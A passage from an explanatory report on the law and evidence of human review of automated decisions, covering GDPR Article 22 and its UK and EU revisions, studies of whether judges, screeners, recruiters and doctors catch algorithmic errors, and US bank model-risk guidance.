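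Levitina argues that the GDPR also lacks adequate rules on the quality of reviewers. They may lack knowledge or bring their own biases, and the person affected has no influence over who reviews the case. She proposes that institutions set standards for reviewers and assess them as part of the system. Institutions would also have to tell people in every case about automated processing and how much of the decision a human made. That disclosure would leave a bank with much less to gain from having a clerk approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

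### Britain drops the general ban

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A British bank can now make significant decisions solely by software without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards. Under Article 22C, people can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data are still more tightly restricted.

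A British bank can openly choose the 75-hour arrangement in the table. The ICO tells employers that they may either involve a person meaningfully in every case or automate and apply the safeguards. Because the bank no longer has to hide automation, it has much less reason to appoint a token reviewer. It still has some reason, since clicking takes 28 hours and review takes 75.

The change also leaves it to applicants to ask for a review. Little is lost if the 300 who ask are the ones with something wrong in their files. But the woman with the missing credit limit doesn't know anything is wrong, so she may well be among the 9,700 who don't ask.

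While the law was still a bill, some peers wanted it to cover "predominantly" automated decisions too. The government argued that such decisions already involve meaningful human oversight. Lord Clement-Jones disputed this in a January 2025 debate, pointing out that the bill didn't clearly define that involvement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The ICO's findings about recruitment suggest his objection was sound. However, "predominantly" would have created a new threshold to dispute, giving employers a reason to claim that the software's share was just under half.

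Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes a power in the bill for ministers to specify by regulation when meaningful human involvement has taken place. Ministers could use it to demand more of reviewers or to declare that very little involvement is enough.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would add duties that don't depend on whether a decision is solely automated. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), it wants institutions to disclose when they use AI systems that significantly affect people and to explain what they use them for. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even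 though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. The government had two months to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Watching the system

The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to the system, so they don't depend on a decision being "solely" automated. If a bank uses a high-risk AI system to assess borrowers, the act's oversight rules apply whether or not an officer signs each refusal.

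Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively, which means they can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties partly answers the Joint Committee's complaint, because a bank can't oversee a system properly if the developer provided no means of oversight.

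These articles generally don't require anyone to review each decision. Systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, are an exception, and two people normally have to confirm a match. A bank could comply by having a trained officer watch for unusual patterns and stop the system when something looks wrong. That might catch a fault that affects hundreds of applicants, but it would probably miss one credit limit that a card issuer failed to report, so the woman would still need her GDPR right to have a person look at her case.

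She will also have to wait for the AI Act's protection. The duties for systems used in hiring, credit scoring and the act's other listed areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were available, while the European Parliament insisted on a fixed date.

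### More involvement for bigger decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal government departments, requires more human involvement when a decision could have more serious effects. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers place it on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with little or no effect on people to level IV for those with very serious and irreversible effects. Software can make decisions at levels I and II without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at specified points, and a person must make the final decision.

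This matches the common intuition that a parking fine needs less human attention than a deportation, and it leaves reviewers more time for serious cases. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so one that wants to save money has a reason to play down the harm by describing the effects as moderate, rather than to exaggerate the reviewer's role. Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge a level that looks too low. They can't do the same when a department overstates how carefully a clerk reviewed its decisions.

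| Rule | Decisions it covers | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | Make the decision, or review it on request if a contract or consent exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, with serious effects | Review the decision on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Those involving high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it |
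| Canada's directive | Automated decisions by federal departments | Nothing directly at the two lower levels, make the final decision at the two higher ones |

The UK rules also make it easier for an applicant to find out when the human reviewer does nothing. If she asks for a review and gets a form letter back, she has some evidence of a breach. The GDPR's main rule requires the review to happen before she hears anything, so she has no way of checking that it took place.

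### Rewriting Article 22

The EU may soon move closer to the British arrangement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would have reworded the article to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use.

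At present, a bank that wants to rely on that exception has to show that automating the decision is necessary for the contract. The test is narrow under the 2017 guidelines. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist, but an institution that could use an effective and less intrusive method can't call automation necessary. A bank with enough loan officers would struggle to meet the test, because they could have made the decision themselves. Under the Commission's proposal, the fact that a human could also make the decision would no longer prevent a bank from relying on the exception.

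National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed position on this more than once. An early compromise text deleted the whole amendment, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi warned that the Commission's version could make automated decisions easier to justify whenever there was a contract, and urged negotiators not to reopen the question.

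The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the language of a right but appears to have kept the Commission's point about contracts in its explanatory text. If several automated methods would work equally well, the institution should choose the least intrusive one.

The Council settled its position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes a text mainly about the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting. The June draft is therefore the best guide to what governments want for Article 22, though they may have changed the wording since. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany objected, among other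 things, that nobody had assessed how the cookie rule changes would work in practice. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then.

If the June wording survives, the Vienna bank could automate its loan decisions even if it had loan officers who could make them. The woman would keep her rights to human intervention, to give her side and to contest the refusal, and the bank would still have to explain the refusal if she asked. But she would lose the expectation that a person normally considers her application first. That is a smaller loss than some critics suggest, because a review that consists of a click does little to protect her, but it is still a loss for people whose banks reviewed applications properly.

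Under the amendment, Uber could have argued more easily that using software to block drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, but it would still have had to provide the safeguards and tell drivers about the automated decisions.

Recruitment may be the next big test of Article 22. The EDPB plans an action on recruitment in 2027, and the AI Act's oversight duties for hiring software won't apply to EU employers until that December. So for most of 2027, a regulator that finds a manager glancing at 300 red ratings will have to rely on Article 22's requirement that human involvement be meaningful.

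## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A manager who read all 300 red-rated applications properly would probably satisfy a regulator. But the applicants would be no better off if the manager then upheld every one of the software's ratings, including the wrong ones.

Researchers have tested reviewers many times, but the results are easy to misread because the studies measure different things. Suppose, with made-up figures, that loan officers get 15 in 100 applications wrong on their own, a model gets 8 wrong on its own, and officers who see the model's score get 10 wrong. Seeing the score reduces the officers' errors from 15 to 10, but that is still 2 more than the model makes without them. Neither comparison shows how many of the model's 8 mistakes the officers caught, since they might have caught 5 and added 7 of their own.

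### Experiments with risk scores

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which hundreds of online workers predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. A second study added predictions about loans. Participants made better predictions when they saw a risk score, but they still did worse than the score alone and were bad at judging when it was wrong. A high score also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

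These were amateurs whose decisions had no consequences. Green nonetheless thought the problem was general, and in 2022 he criticised 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his complaint that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the job. He also warned that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

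The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who pooled 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

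A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a reviewer spots 60% of a model's wrong refusals but also reverses 5% of the right ones.

| Wrong refusals among 10,000 | Wrong refusals the reviewer reverses | Right refusals the reviewer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 200 | 120 | 490 |

A reviewer who improves on a poor model's decisions adds mistakes when the model is good. A bank with a good model might still want to keep the reviewer if they prevent wrongful refusals, because wrongly refusing someone a mortgage may be worse than approving a loan that goes bad. Studies that count every error equally can't show whether the reviewer is worth keeping.

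*Humanwashing* infers from the 2024 results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which doesn't follow. If a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy while the people using it improve from 85% to 90%, their decisions are better than before, even though they used to be more accurate than the model alone and are now less accurate.

### Judges who override

Real judges have more training than online workers, and more at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but this city's courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing results from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They then compared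 each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone wouldn't make a judge look inaccurate.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to factors the algorithm had no data on, such as mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

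The comparison is fair in that city because the law tells its bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges in Virginia departed from a risk tool's sentencing recommendations in systematic ways, and that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes two of those departures. Judges spared young people the longer sentences the tool would have produced, but sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

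Many people would welcome the leniency towards young defendants and condemn the harshness towards Black defendants, but both came from the same freedom to override the tool. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that following the tool strictly would also have had drawbacks, including slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for young defendants.

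### Who gets blamed for an override

Kentucky shows how fear of blame can affect a judge's decision. Its pretrial tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a score up to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Judges already had these risk levels in June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

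Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the top of the moderate band, even though it added no new information about any defendant. Albright attributes this to judges being able to share the blame if someone they release on the tool's advice commits a crime. Albright didn't observe what judges were thinking, but this explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that they had learned something about the defendants.

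A loan officer may reason the same way. If she overrides the model's refusal and the loan goes bad, the mistake is hers, whereas the bank will probably never find out about a wrong refusal she signed.

*Ghosting the Machine* recounts that the Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that racial disparities in release grew. A tool can therefore pass every fairness test before deployment and still contribute to unequal results, because people choose which of its recommendations to reject.

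### When screeners caught the errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a fault in a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The fault fed the tool some wrong data, often a zero where a family had a record, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and check what staff had done.

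Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, which suggests that staff were right to investigate the first group more often.

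Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop them. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases it marked and 57% of those it had marked by mistake, so their review gave some protection. But most of the wrongly marked families still went through an unnecessary investigation, which is a serious intrusion.

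The study couldn't test what made the difference, but De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss several likely reasons. Staff had the details of the call, and they had the time and access to check the county's own records, which were correct even when the tool's copy wasn't. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

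The tool gave no explanation of its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led staff to believe that the family had no history and to skip checking.

The case is limited evidence, because most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong and a corrected score is still only a prediction about a child. But it shows trained staff resisting bad advice in real cases. An abstract reposted by The Talking Machines, apparently from a later version of the study, adds that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller with staff deciding than they would have been under the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect.

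Two randomised trials have since tested similar tools. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of about five social workers consult a score for a random share of 4,681 referrals. Children in those referrals had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams shifted their attention towards children who later proved to be at risk of harm, rather than simply investigating those with the highest scores. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some work in piecing together a family's past, which left more time to discuss what had changed at home. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

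It is less certain whether the algorithm would have done even better alone, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group with no human involvement. Grimon and Mills estimated that group's results instead, and conclude that people with the score would probably have done better than the score alone.

The other trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports may have fallen partly because more of these children no longer lived at home. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

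Both trials show that a score can help experienced staff. Neither counted how many wrong scores the staff caught, so the Allegheny accident is more direct evidence of whether staff catch mistakes.

### Reviewing a biased recruiter

Recruiters reading résumés have much less information than a hotline worker with a family's records. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The university's researchers wanted to know whether that review would stop a biased tool.

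Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided him therefore had to favour one group by two to one. The researchers simulated an AI that recommended candidates with a chosen amount of racial bias. For high-status jobs, the results were:

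| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

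People reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them.

Nobody could have identified the bias from one set of résumés, and each participant saw only three sets with recommendations, so it would be harsh to call them careless. Even an unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified men at random would pick both white men one time in six. The candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. The experiment shows that reading one application at a time is a poor way to find discrimination, even for a reviewer who wants to find it.

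The participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience seemed to do no better. At the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues did test professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants, all real people, and chose one from each pair. Those applying for a "job" had added up numbers against the clock, and those applying for a "loan" had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

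A third of them decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a fair AI that ignored both. The researchers told those who had AI advice which kind of AI it came from, warned them if it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had counted.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared when professionals used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the discriminatory one. The fair AI didn't remove bias about nationality, partly because people kept choosing according to their own preferences.

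Yet they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still fail to stop its discrimination.

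The warning may also have failed because the discriminatory AI was more accurate, at about 92% against 85%, so someone paid by results had a motive to use it. Real recruiters have much the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers clear guidelines on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. Both measures seem useful, but the experiment did not test them.

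### Checking a language model's answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. People miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Language models may make the second mistake especially tempting, because they often give fluent arguments for wrong answers.

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and all of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered recommendations. The trial was small, and real models rarely fail half the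 time, but the participants were experts who had just been trained to check the output.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar in 2023 among consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong unless the user noticed a clue in some interview notes. About 84% of consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those using it after a short training session. The training may have made them more confident in the tool without making them better at checking it.

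Newer models would get many of these questions right. Fewer mistakes would then reach a reviewer, but that may make the remaining ones harder to catch.

### Rare mistakes and fading skill

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing loan files is a different task, but a loan officer who has agreed with the model 99 times in a row also has little reason to expect a problem in the next file.

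De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found people rely on software more when a task is complex or they are in a hurry, and less when they expect to have to account for their decision. A reviewer with only 96 seconds for each case is therefore badly placed to catch subtle mistakes.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

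The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study covered only 1,443 patients, who weren't randomly assigned, so a change in workload or in the kind of patient examined without AI could explain part of it. If the effect is real, relying on AI could erode the skill that may have helped most in Allegheny County, where staff knew how to assess a family without the score. A bank that automates its lending for ten years may have no one left who can properly review a refusal.

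### Do the remedies work?

A common proposal is to make reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed to a view before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method makes people more independent, but that improves decisions only if their judgment is good on the cases where they disagree with the software. It also takes as long as deciding without software, which gives a bank less reason to buy the software.

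Showing the model's uncertainty has a similar limitation. In experiments published in 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people rely on an AI more when it was likely to be right. But people's decisions didn't become more accurate, because they had little to add when the AI was unsure. A confidence score also can't show that the data are wrong. The woman's scorecard would have given 604 with the same confidence if no record anywhere had contained her credit limit.

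Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports a newer experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the Commission's experiment, people saw the weight given to gender and nationality next to each applicant and still followed the recommendations. An explanation gives reviewers a reason to object only if they know that something in it is false or unacceptable and have an incentive to act on that knowledge.

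Bias training looks weak too. Some participants in the résumé study took a test of unconscious associations before they began. Wilson and colleagues report that this raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The most promising remedy is to send reviewers fewer, well-chosen cases. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose results appeared in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a system in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the higher detection rate can't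 be attributed to the routing alone.

Routing depends on the software identifying which cases are doubtful, and a serious data error can make a wrong refusal look clear-cut. A bank that sends only borderline scores to an officer would probably have caught the woman's missing limit, since her 604 was close to the cut-off of 620. If her file had wrongly listed four missed payments, she might have scored 450, and no officer would have reviewed her case.

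### The person in the crumple zone

Reviewers who can't realistically prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

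One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they seldom did so. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on these. Elish doesn't deny the errors, but points out that years of automation had affected what the pilots could do when it stopped.

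An officer who has 96 seconds to approve a refusal is in a similar position. Agreeing with the model is usually the safe choice inside the bank. But if the refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the officer's name is on it, and the bank can tell a court that a trained employee reviewed the case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so.

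Defenders of human review reply that accuracy is not its only purpose. Wilson and colleagues' reasons for keeping a person involved include accountability and reasoning that people can challenge. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has also linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. The argument that a hearing respects people's dignity doesn't depend on accuracy either.

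This reply works well for appeals. An applicant who appeals can bring a payslip or credit card statement that the software never had, which gives the reviewer the same kind of advantage the hotline staff had over their faulty tool. A reviewer who reverses 5% of correct refusals also does less damage on appeal, because far fewer cases reach the reviewer.

Human review works much less well for routine sign-off. The officer who approves refusals before they go out hears nothing from the applicant and usually knows nothing the model doesn't. If the bank wants someone to be accountable to the applicant, it would do better to name the manager who approved the model and its cut-off than the officer who had 90 seconds to check the result.

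## What do financial supervisors expect of firms that use AI models?

The manager who approved the woman's scorecard can answer for it only if somebody checked that it worked. Bank supervisors have asked for such checks for longer than most regulators have, because a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. American supervisors issued detailed guidance in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with a shorter, more flexible version that leaves out the newest kinds of AI.

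The guidance is about model risk, the risk of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Supervisors have mainly focused on the bank's own losses. Checks that protect the bank often protect applicants too, but some mistakes hurt applicants and cost the bank almost nothing.

### What banks did under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve issued the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The guidance covered any method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. Both the woman's scorecard and a neural network doing the same job would have counted as models.

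A bank that followed SR 11-7 kept an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. Developers tested each model's accuracy and stability, tried it on a range of inputs, and documented it well enough for a stranger to understand. People who had neither built the model nor stood to gain from it then validated it. For the scorecard, they might have done the following:

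- To check the design, they would ask why the scorecard replaces a missing credit limit with the highest past balance, and run some files through it with the limit deleted.
- To monitor the scorecard in use, they would watch for changes in the data. If a large card issuer stopped reporting limits, the share of files without one might jump from 2% to 9%.
- To analyse outcomes, they would compare the defaults it had predicted with the defaults that happened.

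The bank also reviewed each model at least once a year to see whether it still worked as intended.

SR 11-7 centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get the model changed. An analyst who reports to the head of lending might spot the problem with missing limits and still lose the argument if fixing it would delay a launch. Supervisors therefore looked at the validators' incentives and standing in the bank as well as their expertise.

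A validator is much better placed to find this kind of fault than an officer who signs refusals, because the validator may have several weeks to examine 10,000 files, while the officer may have 96 seconds to examine one.

But even a good validator has trouble finding wrongful refusals. Suppose a bank approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants. Of those approved, 600 default, and of the 2,000 refused, 1,500 would have repaid. The bank eventually learns about all 600 defaults but usually about none of the 1,500 applicants it should have approved, so comparing predictions with outcomes reveals bad loans more reliably than wrongful refusals.

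### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

SR 26-2 keeps inventories, testing, validation and effective challenge but applies them to fewer methods. It now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The woman's scorecard probably still counts because its developers used statistics to set the points, though a bank could argue that adding up a few points isn't complex. A rule such as "refuse anyone with an income below $20,000" would fall outside the guidance, as would the income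 averaging used in Robodebt.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking.

Banks are also supposed to match their effort to a model's "materiality", which combines its exposure (how much business depends on it) with its purpose. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need only to list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. Here is how two models might compare at a bank with $40 billion in assets, using made-up figures:

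| Model | Loans | Amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property lending | 200 | $2 billion |
| Small personal loans | 40,000 | $40 million |

The personal loan model affects 200 times as many loans but only 2% as much money. If the bank measures exposure by the size of the portfolio, as the guidance suggests it can, this model will get less scrutiny even though it affects far more people. Considering each model's purpose would probably not narrow the difference, because both manage financial risk, and the agencies generally treat models that do so as riskier.

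SR 26-2 also defines model risk more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. It means "the potential for adverse *financial* consequences" (emphasis added), whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences and gave damage to a bank's reputation as an example. If the rule about missing limits wrongly refused 600 people a year, and each loan would have earned $300, the bank would lose $180,000, which it would hardly notice. The 600 people might have to borrow at a higher rate or do without a car.

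The new guidance is looser about validation too. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with extra limits or closer monitoring. Validators still need enough independence to be objective, but the agencies now judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation. For models whose theory is hard to assess, validators can compare the model with others or use interpretability measures, which presumably include tools such as SHAP. This is realistic for neural networks, but it means that some validators will rely on explanation software with known weaknesses.

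### Guidance that a bank can ignore

The agencies state in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This was less of a change than it sounds, because an OCC regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile) has barred examiners since 2021 from formally criticising a bank for failing to comply with supervisory guidance. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

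Many banks had treated SR 11-7 almost like a rule. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks didn't have to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the clarification as correcting earlier misinterpretations.

Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A lender that sends false reasons for a refusal violates credit law, however small the sum. But in August the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). A later article, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026), adds that the rule makes it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally and leaves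 banks more responsible for managing risk. An examiner who found the $180,000 mistake would probably have to treat it as a breach of consumer law, because it poses no threat to the bank.

### No guidance for language models

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their ordinary risk management to decide for themselves which controls suit these systems.

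The guidance covers a bank that uses logistic regression to score applicants. It no longer applies if the bank replaces the regression with a language model that reads the whole application, even though the new system is harder to test and its stated reasons are harder to check. The agencies were reasonably concerned that detailed advice would soon be out of date, but they could have applied the general principles and left out the detail, since the principle of testing a system before using it does not depend on the technology.

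The agencies said in April that they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners already discuss AI in every routine examination, paying particular attention to higher-risk uses such as lending and customer verification. The examiners have mainly been gathering facts and haven't required particular practices.

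A commentary in American Banker suggests that supervisors could ask any bank who is accountable for each AI agent now running in an important process. The bank has to name a person, not a committee or a department, and should be able to do so without making a phone call first. This is a good test, partly because a bank can pass it without understanding how a neural network works internally.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

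The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a guide for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The guide therefore covers ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors, though it is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

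James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the OCC's supervisory framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks. It does show them what examiners may consider, so a sensible bank will probably read it.

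Its main principle is that controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The technology's sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

This sorts systems better than SR 26-2, which excludes fixed rules even if they could do as much harm as Robodebt's.

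The framework groups its sixteen components under six "pillars". The right-hand column below applies them to the hypothetical loan-servicing agent that drafts reminders and proposes account freezes.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Let it propose a freeze but not carry one out |
| Risk | The consequences if its output is wrong | Record that a wrongful freeze could stop someone paying rent |
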